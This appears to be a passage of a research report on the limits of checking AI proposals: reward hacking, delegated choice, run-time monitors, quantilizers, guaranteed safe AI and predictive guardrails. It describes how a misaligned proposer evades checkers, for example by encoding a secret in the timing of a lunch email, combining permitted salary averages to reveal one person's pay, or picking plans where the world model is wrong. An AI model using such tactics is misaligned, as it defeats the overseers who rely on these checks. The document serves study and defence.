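The town's agent takes money from water only because it is rewarded for roads and schools, whereas a hostile agent might ruin the water for its own reasons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a similar case, in which a robot may destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. The best result a person can guarantee with that robot is no gain and no loss, by switching it off immediately. They get better results when the reward is regularly updated, but they assume an "efficient" robot, which gives up omitted attributes only as far as the rewarded ones require. A misaligned proposer has no reason to be efficient in this sense.

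### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A reward can omit something a person values without conflicting with that person's preferences. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the reward pays 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a set of clean rooms that earns more than another is never worth less to the owner. But if the reward pays only for the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone, which the owner values at 1, to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values at 2.

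The reward the designer writes down is a proxy for the true reward, which measures what people want. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent acts. Let *J*₁ be a policy's expected true reward and *J*₂ its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no two policies have this relationship, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable as a pair.

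Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxies are unhackable once the agent may randomise freely. For example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe for a robot with fixed behaviour but becomes hackable when the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.5 to 0.6.

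A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If a proxy reward and the true reward weight those frequencies differently, and the agent can adjust the frequencies in every direction, some small adjustment raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't prevent this.

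Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that they exist for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. The correction matters, for example, when there are only two policies, A and B. If the true reward scores A higher, a proxy that scores the two differently must either score A higher, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or score B higher, which makes it hackable.

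These results establish whether a bad pair of policies exists, not how much worse the outcome gets or how likely an agent is to find it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also admit that their definition may be too strict, because it counts cases where the proxy gives excellent behaviour a low score. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue one. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many situations and actions, and only rewards that depend on the current situation and action.

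The definition fits poorly for a checker that only accepts or rejects. If acceptance scores 1 and rejection scores 0, a checker that accepts only "do nothing" is hackable, because it scores doing nothing above a useful job, even though it lets no harmful action through. A checker that accepts everything lets every harmful action through, yet it is unhackable because it never ranks one proposal above another. The theorem is a warning against using a score to steer a powerful optimiser, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular set of permitted proposals is safe.

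*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, which serves as the baseline. The proxy is hackable if optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of harm, since somebody ends up worse off than before.

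A small mistake in a proxy reward can produce a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with an intermediate state on the way to a valuable goal. The proxy wrongly gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets more proxy reward on average by staying forever at the intermediate state, where the true reward is negative.

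### Work that nobody measures

Employers met this problem long before AI designers did. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to spend less time on anything the tests leave out. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the model, a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent who divides effort among several tasks. A stronger reward for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. The town's agent shifts money in the same way. The hackable attic reward has a similar fault, because it ranks measured work above unmeasured work that the owner values more.

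Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. They assume that a task's quality has *N* dimensions and that the evaluation covers only *K* < *N* of them. The agent has limited effort and responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the principal really wants. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance.

In the town example, let λ be ½ and let the evaluation reward roads and schools at their true weights. The agent then gives roads and schools a weight of 1 each, and water a weight of ½. With square roots, the agent's best allocation is proportional to the squares of these weights, so it spends about 5.33 each on roads and schools and 1.33 on water. This allocation is worth 5.77, which is more than 4.9 because the agent cares somewhat about water, but still less than 6. Wang and Huang prove for their model in general that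 the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation misses, and that the principal gets less than the best possible result.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation team that can cover five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. As tools are added, the fraction covered tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

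The weak point is the assumption that each dimension needs its own evaluation, with its own resources. One rule can cover many pairs of tools. "Send nothing outside the company" applies to every combination of tools that might produce a message. Wang and Huang reply to a related objection by arguing that an evaluator with a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however much it examines. That does not follow, because what matters is whether the rule takes every good into account, not how many outputs it has. A single score equal to the sum of the three square roots would lead the town's agent straight to 4, 4, 4, and so would a yes-or-no rule that requires at least 4 units for each good.

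The theorem also describes a mild form of misalignment, since the agent still gives some positive weight to everything the principal values. The model doesn't include a proposer that wants the water to be bad, which would give it a negative weight. Wang and Huang do conjecture that agents make their work harder to evaluate once they are capable enough, and they give a partial argument for this.

### Choosing from a permitted set

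A principal who can't design a good reward may offer none and only restrict what the agent may do. Someone writing rules for a checker is in a similar position. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a principal who fixes a set of permitted projects and an agent who picks its favourite of the permitted projects available to it. The principal can verify the chosen project's features but never learns what else the agent could have proposed.

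Suppose a firm could make either of two mergers. Merger A would raise its profits by 10 and cost consumers 2, a total gain of 8. Merger B would raise its profits by 6 and benefit consumers by 5, a total gain of 11. A regulator who wants the largest total might permit any merger with a positive total. The firm would then propose A, because it earns more from it. If the regulator permits only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm has to propose B, and the total is higher. But if A is the only merger available, the regulator following this stricter rule blocks a gain of 8.

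In the general model, a project gives the agent a payoff *u*, and the principal values it at *v* + α*u*, where *v* covers the principal's own concerns and α is the weight the principal puts on the agent's interests. Each project is an independent draw from a known distribution. Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best rule is to permit a project if *v* ≥ *r*(*u*), where the threshold *r* depends on the agent's payoff.

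If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the best bar for the principal is higher than the naive one, which admits every project the principal would like. When the naive bar is raised slightly, the principal loses almost nothing, because the excluded projects were barely worth having, and the agent sometimes has to choose a project that the principal likes much more. The benefit of excluding a project grows with *u*, its value to the agent, because the agent would choose it over more alternatives. The gap between the two bars therefore widens as *u* increases.

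One can solve their equation by hand in a simple case. Let *u* be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and *v* anywhere from −1 to 1, independently, and let the principal care only about *v*. If the number of available projects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with a mean of μ, the best bar is

*r*(*u*) = μ*u* / (4 + μ*u*).

When the agent has an average of 4 projects to choose from, a project that gives it the maximum payoff of 1 must be worth at least 0.5 to the principal, rather than the naive minimum of zero. With an average of 12, the minimum rises to 0.75. Armstrong and Vickers prove that, under some technical conditions, the principal should permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from. This suggests that a specification should become stricter as the proposer gets better at searching.

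The opposite advice can apply when the agent has to work to find projects. A principal may then permit some projects that are bad for it, because being able to propose them encourages the agent to search.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much the principal loses by delegating. The agent draws *n* candidates independently from a known distribution and proposes one. The benchmark is what the principal would get by seeing all *n* candidates and choosing its favourite. They prove that, whatever the agent wants, the principal can secure at least half of that amount on average by setting a suitable minimum payoff for the proposals it accepts. The guaranteed share rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, if the two parties' payoffs are independent and vary continuously. They also show that a fixed set of acceptable proposals can achieve anything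 that a more elaborate exchange of messages can.

The guarantee of one half comes from a result about when to stop and accept an offer. Ignoring ties, the principal can set the bar θ so that there is an even chance that at least one candidate reaches it. The principal then gets at least θ half the time. For any one candidate, there is a probability of at least ½ that all the others fall below the bar, and then the agent has nothing else to offer if this candidate reaches it. The principal therefore also collects, on average, at least half of the total amount by which candidates exceed θ. The best candidate is never worth more than θ plus that total excess, so the principal gets, on average, at least half of the best candidate's value.

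The argument does not depend on the agent's preferences, so it holds even if the agent always proposes the worst acceptable candidate. In easy cases the principal gets much more than half the value of searching in person. Suppose there are 100 candidates, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the principal accepts only values of at least 0.95. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one candidate qualifies, so the principal expects at least 0.94. Searching in person would give an average of 0.99.

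This is reassuring about misaligned proposers only under assumptions that a misaligned AI could break. The most important is that the principal can tell what a proposal is worth to it. If the checker's score leaves something out, clearing the bar guarantees nothing about the proposal's real value. A proposer that searches through candidates can then, like the purchasing agent, look for one that clears the bar but has a hidden harm.

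The model also assumes that the agent prefers any accepted proposal to nothing, or is at worst indifferent, so the agent has no reason to hold back. An AI that wanted a project to fail could submit only proposals below the bar, and the principal would get nothing. Finally, the principal has to know *n* and the distribution to set the bar, but an AI can search far longer than anyone expects and can design proposals instead of drawing them at random. An accepted proposal still reaches the bar if the principal judges values correctly, but the guarantee of half the best result no longer holds.

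Later work extends the guarantee to principals who accept several proposals together. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, the principal can still achieve a fixed share of the best result if every subset of a permitted set of proposals is also permitted. But the principal must know what the accepted proposals are worth, which can be hard when the proposals together have effects that none has alone.

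### Two averages and one salary

A company's rule lets an AI agent ask for the average salary of any group of at least nine people, but never for an individual's salary. The agent asks about a team of ten and learns that their average is 50,000. It then asks about nine of them and gets an average of 49,000. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 441,000, so the tenth person earns 59,000.

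Both requests obey the rule and neither reveals the salary on its own, so a checker that judges each request separately has no reason to refuse either one. A checker that remembers earlier requests can refuse the second, but it still needs a rule for deciding which combinations reveal too much. Even if it refuses any group that differs from an earlier group by fewer than ten people, three averages can still reveal the salary.

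Call the tenth person Dana and the other nine group A, and let group B be nine people from another team. The agent asks for these averages:

- Group A and Dana: 50,000 for ten people, a total of 500,000.
- Group B and Dana: 50,900 for ten people, a total of 509,000.
- Groups A and B: 49,500 for eighteen people, a total of 891,000.

Any two of these groups differ by at least ten people. But the sum of the first two totals includes everyone in A and B once and Dana twice, so subtracting the third total leaves 118,000, which is twice Dana's salary.

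A better checker could treat each answer as an equation and refuse any request that would let someone solve for an individual's salary. This works for the averages the checker has supplied, but it can't account for what the agent has learned elsewhere. If the nine people in group A have told the agent their salaries, the agent can work out Dana's from the first average, even though the checker has seen only one ordinary request.

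### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a run-time monitor could enforce. His monitor watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break the rule. It can remember the past, but it can't see the future or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

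- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program at any attempt to send a message. A monitor with this kind of memory would also have caught the purchasing agent whose three small orders together broke the daily limit.

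Rules about what must eventually happen fail the third condition. A monitor can't enforce "every customer who pays eventually gets served", because however long the customer has waited, the service might still come. Even if the monitor blocks everything else the seller tries to do after taking the money, it can't make the seller deliver.

Rules about information fail the first condition. Suppose an agent has read a file about a secret merger. It emails a friend "Lunch at noon?" if the merger is going ahead and "Lunch at one?" if it isn't. Either email looks harmless. To recognise the leak, the monitor would have to know what the agent would have written if the file had said something different. Remembering every past step doesn't help, because the agent never ran with a different file.

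The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no emails after the agent has read the file. That prevents this leak but also blocks every legitimate email. As with containment verification, the ban works only if it covers every way to send a message, and Schneider notes that some of these ways may be deep inside the system.

A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property if it can't prevent the event that violates it. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

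Schneider's limits apply to monitors that watch a program run. A checker that examines the program's code in advance can reason about all its possible runs, so it can sometimes rule out leaks that a monitor would miss. Such a checker can do little with the AI models in current agents, because nobody can yet tell from a model's billions of numerical weights which emails it would send.

### Choosing at random from the top

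All these failures get worse as the proposer searches harder, so another approach is to limit the search. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. If it maximises profit, it ignores whether its trades cause a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades of ordinary human traders. It ranks them by the stated goal and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

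The guarantee takes one step to prove. Picking at random from the top 1% makes each action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If every action has some harm that is zero or more, the average harm can therefore increase at most 100 times. In general,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

Suppose one in every 100,000 orders that a company's human buyers place does $1 million of damage and the rest do none, so the expected harm is $10 per order. With *q* = 1%, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1,000 per order, and at most one order in 1,000 is harmful. An agent that searched for the highest score might choose the harmful order every time if it scored best.

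The bound holds even if nobody knows which harms the goal omits, and it holds for any ranking, including one made by a hostile AI. A trusted program could draw 1,000 orders from the buyers' usual pattern, let an untrusted AI rank them and then pick one at random from the top ten. Even if the AI put every harmful order at the top, the expected harm would be at most 100 times the buyers' own. But the trusted program has to do the drawing, because if the AI submits a single order and says it chose at random, the checker can't confirm that.

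The argument depends mainly on the assumption about the trusted distribution. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to mention some failures when they write a goal, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) finds that quantilizing gives a better guarantee than the alternatives when the demonstrations are good enough and the stated goal overestimates performance. When the goal underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives the better guarantee.

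A factor of 100 may also be too much. If one order in 1,000 is harmful, a company that places 1,000 independent orders a year has a 63% chance of at least one harmful order. A larger *q* lowers the risk but brings the choice closer to an ordinary human one. The risk can grow even more in long plans. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with *q* = 10%, the bound for the whole plan is 10¹⁰ times the original harm. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the trusted distribution must then contain whole plans.

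The main drawback is that the quantilizer can choose only actions that the trusted source might have produced. If a company uses a very capable AI to get plans its own staff would never think of, a quantilizer can't provide them, because the trusted distribution gives those plans a probability of zero.

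## Checking plans against a model of the world

A purchase order or a formal proof contains everything its checker examines, but whether a plan for running a dam floods anyone depends on the rain, the gates and who lives downstream. To judge such a plan by its consequences, a checker needs a model of the world to predict them.

### Three components and a dam

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes what the AI's outputs would do and how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the output meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box.

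Suppose a reservoir can hold 100 units of water and contains 80 at midnight. An AI proposes how much to release in each hour of the next day. The world model is a single equation: the new level is the old level plus inflow minus release. Hydrologists can't predict the inflow exactly, so the model allows anything from 0 to 3 units an hour. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100.

If the plan releases 2 units an hour, the reservoir could gain 1 unit an hour and reach 104 by the next midnight, so the verifier rejects it. A plan that releases 2.5 units an hour can end no higher than 92, so it passes. More inflow always means a higher level, so checking the highest inflow covers every pattern of rain within the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model lists a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must clear the plan for all of them.

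They also require the model to include every effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate those effects where feasible. The dam's model leaves out everything downstream. A plan that releases 40 units at three in the morning and 1 unit in every other hour can't take the level above 89, so it passes, even if the sudden release sweeps away a campsite.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read. They consider the guarantees strong only at the top three of their eleven levels of verifier.

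### How model error enters the guarantee

For a given plan, let *M* be the model's probability distribution over outcomes, *W* the real distribution and *H* the set of harmful outcomes. The total variation distance between *M* and *W* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose this distance is at most *d*. Since *H* is one of those sets, *W*(*H*) can exceed *M*(*H*) by at most *d*. If the verifier has shown that *M*(*H*) is at most *e*, then

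*W*(*H*) ≤ *M*(*H*) + *d* ≤ *e* + *d*.

If the verifier proves a risk of at most one in a million in the model, and the model may be off by 1%, the true risk could be just over 1%. Proving that the risk is zero in the model would barely change that figure. No one can improve the bound without knowing more about the error, because the full 1% might be harm that the model leaves out.

Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day and 0.016% for a year. The bound for a year offers almost no assurance, though it doesn't mean that a disaster is likely.

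### Why the proposer changes the error

The value of *d* depends on the plan. Suppose the model of the dam assumes that the gates always move as instructed, but the real motors jam if they run more than 40 times a day. Human operators move the gates three or four times a day, so the model has closely matched years of records. An AI that understands the motors could propose opening and closing a gate every ten minutes. The average release is the same, so the plan passes the check. Then the gate jams shut, and in heavy rain the water can reach the top of the dam in under seven hours.

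Suppose the rules permit 10,000 plans, and the model is exact for all but ten, each of which has a *d* of 0.9. The average *d* is then 0.0009, so a plan drawn at random has a true risk of at most *e* + 0.09%. But a proposer that can find one of the ten may expose the company to a risk as high as *e* + 90%. An audit that compared the model with reality on 100 random plans would miss all ten about 90% of the time. The guarantee therefore needs a *d* that holds for the worst permitted plan when the proposer chooses the plan.

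The only dangerous errors are those that make a flood look less likely than it is. A model that exaggerates the inflow avoids these errors, even though it may be far from the truth in total variation, which is why it helps to overestimate effects. The operators could also narrow the permitted set, for instance to plans that move each gate at most six times a day, for which they have good records. Quantilizing would help less, because picking from the top 1% could still raise the average error a hundredfold, to 9%.

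In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors also check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't. This defence works only if the warning comes while the backup can still prevent the harm.

### Dickson's limits and a DNA synthesizer

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can supply the required bound on *d* for most of the threats that matter, because proofs are about symbols and an engineered system is a physical object. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool ruled out certain failures from bugs in the code, but it did not cover the descent itself or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions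 have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

Dickson's hardest case is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a new virus is harmless, the checker would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of its starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

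Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but a model that reflects how uncertain we are about human biology might assign so much uncertainty to a new virus that the verifier could approve nothing. They also argued that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the accurate model may exist only inside the untrusted proposer, and if the checker has a worse one, the proposer can exploit the difference.

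A more practical reply is to seek a narrower guarantee. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among their easier targets. Dickson also quoted a broader proposal from the same paper, to bound the risk of harmful applications for any sequence, and the criticism of that proposal stands. The narrower guarantee needs no model of the human body, because the checker compares each order with a list. The proof has to show only that the machine makes what the order describes and rejects anything on the list.

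With this change, *d* can be very small. But a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed will still pass the check, and the guarantee will still be true. Narrowing the claim moves the harm from the model error to the specification gap. The synthesizer would still be useful, because it would stop people from ordering pathogens that biologists already know are dangerous.

### Hatfield-Dodds's four levels

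Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The talk distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification of what a system should do, the implementation, and reality. Errors can enter between any two neighbouring levels. On this view, guaranteed safe AI shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

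At the dam, the desired property is that nobody drowns. The specification requires the water level to stay below 100, which leaves out the campers. The implementation is the program that drives the gates, and it may have bugs. In reality, the motors jam. A proof that the program meets the specification covers only the link between the program and the specification.

People still have to check the world model, but that can be easier than checking the plan directly. Hydrologists can argue about a one-line equation for a reservoir and a range of inflows, but they can't read a plan's consequences from the billions of numbers inside an AI model. A world model is plausibly easier to check than the plan when it describes water in a reservoir, but this is much less plausible when it describes a virus or a political campaign.

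Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark have argued for provably safe systems. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers can design new systems that are feasible to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He adds that physicists understand the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that people are now translating each engineering discipline's models and design rules into formal languages.

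This argument is convincing if the builder wants the bridge to stand. But engineers developed their rules from the failures of bridges that were meant to stand, and that record doesn't show what would happen if a designer searched the permitted designs for one that collapses. Such a design would comply with the rules, so a proof of compliance wouldn't rule it out.

Omohundro's main aim, however, is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks with software that has no security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. The specifications for these can be short, and their environment is mostly digital. Another commenter gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug in it. A proof about the program can't exclude this, because the checker doesn't have the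 code of every server the program might contact. Omohundro's approach would verify the server instead, so that no request could break it, but servers whose owners haven't done this would remain exposed.

Some evidence supports the narrower aim. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, engineers put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and it held up under sustained attack by expert hackers. The test is relevant because the attackers were looking for weaknesses, as an untrusted AI might. It shows that verified components can resist intruders, which is weaker than showing that the helicopter will not crash.

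### What became of ARIA's programme

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, set out to build guaranteed safe AI under programme director David Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would lead to agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

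That aim is now further off. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that a competition for a team to train specialised AI for the programme was cancelled because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who has since become director, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved from training AI to building tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

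ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though the first-round projects continue. One has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. The ARIA *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a £59 million programme focused on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on proofs for production software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

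ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and does not say that Dickson was right about modelling. The original plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects much less if people can get a comparable AI without one. The programme will now produce fewer tests of whether anyone can bound *d* for a physical system. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

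### Bengio's cautious guardrail

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes learning the world model from data and using it to block actions that are too risky. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses a list of possible theories of the world instead of a single model, and updates the probability of each theory as evidence arrives. It decides whether to block an action using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

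Suppose three theories of the dam's gates make these predictions about the plan that moves a gate every ten minutes:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted risk of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| The gates always work | 70% | 0.1% |
| The gates occasionally stick | 25% | 2% |
| The gates jam under heavy use | 5% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 3.6%, so a guardrail that blocked plans above 5% would allow this one if it used the average. The cautious rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, it drops the last theory, and the plan passes because the highest remaining risk estimate is 2%. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three theories and blocks the plan.

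The guarantee comes from a property of Bayesian updating. If the true theory starts with probability *p*, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that its probability never falls below δ*p*. In that case, an α smaller than δ*p* keeps the true theory on the list, so the most pessimistic estimate is never lower than the real risk. This holds for every action at every moment, so a proposer gains nothing by searching for a plan whose estimated risk is too low.

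This is the uniform protection that the simple bound lacked, but its conditions are demanding: the true theory must be on the list from the start, and the system must calculate the probabilities exactly. Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" make identical predictions until someone tampers with the sensors. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

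Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and the game often ended in an explosion. For values in between, it performed much like the simple average. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk at each step, because 25 steps at that risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

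For anything larger than a game, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in that estimate.

### A predictor without goals

A checker that is itself a capable AI might have aims of its own and help the proposer. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, is designing a predictor to avoid this. In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. In July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the design and the formal argument.

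The training data distinguish "this person claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say without imitating them. Training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. As a guardrail, the predictor compares the odds of harm with and without a proposed action. For example, if the limit is a doubling of the odds, the system withholds an action that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, because that roughly triples the odds.

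The main theorem sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small, because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many predictions, which training does not reward. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and the team has proposed experiments to test them.

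The predictor's view of the world comes from its data and starting assumptions. If the data contain no record of gates jamming, an honest predictor will report that the ten-minute plan is safe. The theorem covers neither adversarial queries nor honest mistakes caused by missing data or limited computation. Here the proposer determines the queries because it writes the plans. The predictor's errors may be scattered and unintentional, but a hostile proposer can coordinate them by submitting only the plans whose risk the predictor underestimates.

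### Tests of predictive guardrails

Simpler guardrails that predict consequences already exist. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns from recorded runs how a system moves between states, and intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. In a driving simulator, stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings of collisions. *ProbGuard* used 30 recorded runs for each scenario. An event that happens in 9.5% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of not appearing in any of the 30, so rare dangers can easily be missing from such a model.

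Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model predicts what an agent's next action would lead to and can block it. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, such a world model is near the bottom. The tests covered digital office work and simulated household tasks. These are the scores out of 100 without the guardrail and with it:

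| Agent | Safety, office work | Completion, office work | Tasks done safely, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Safety improved for all four agents in office work, but only Gemini finished more household tasks safely. The guardrail required about six times as much text processing in the office tests and three times as much in the household ones. Several of the predicting models also missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

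Some of the improvement had little to do with accurate prediction. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions given to Qwen's guardrail, its safety score rose to 90.1 while task completion fell to 13.7, because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules. They also replaced the predictions with real results by first running each action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was then 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions, because an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a violation several steps later. The agents were doing ordinary tasks and had no reason to look for plans that the guardrail would misjudge.

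## Proof assistants facing AI-written proofs

Mathematics is the best place to see how a small trusted checker works against a much more capable proposer, because a program can check a proof without a model of the world. The AI model is the proposer, the theorem statement is the specification, and the proof is the certificate. In 2026 AI models wrote proofs far too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians accepted some of them because simple programs had checked every step.

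The shift to AI-written proofs was quick. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had written in 11 days.

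### From source code to kernel

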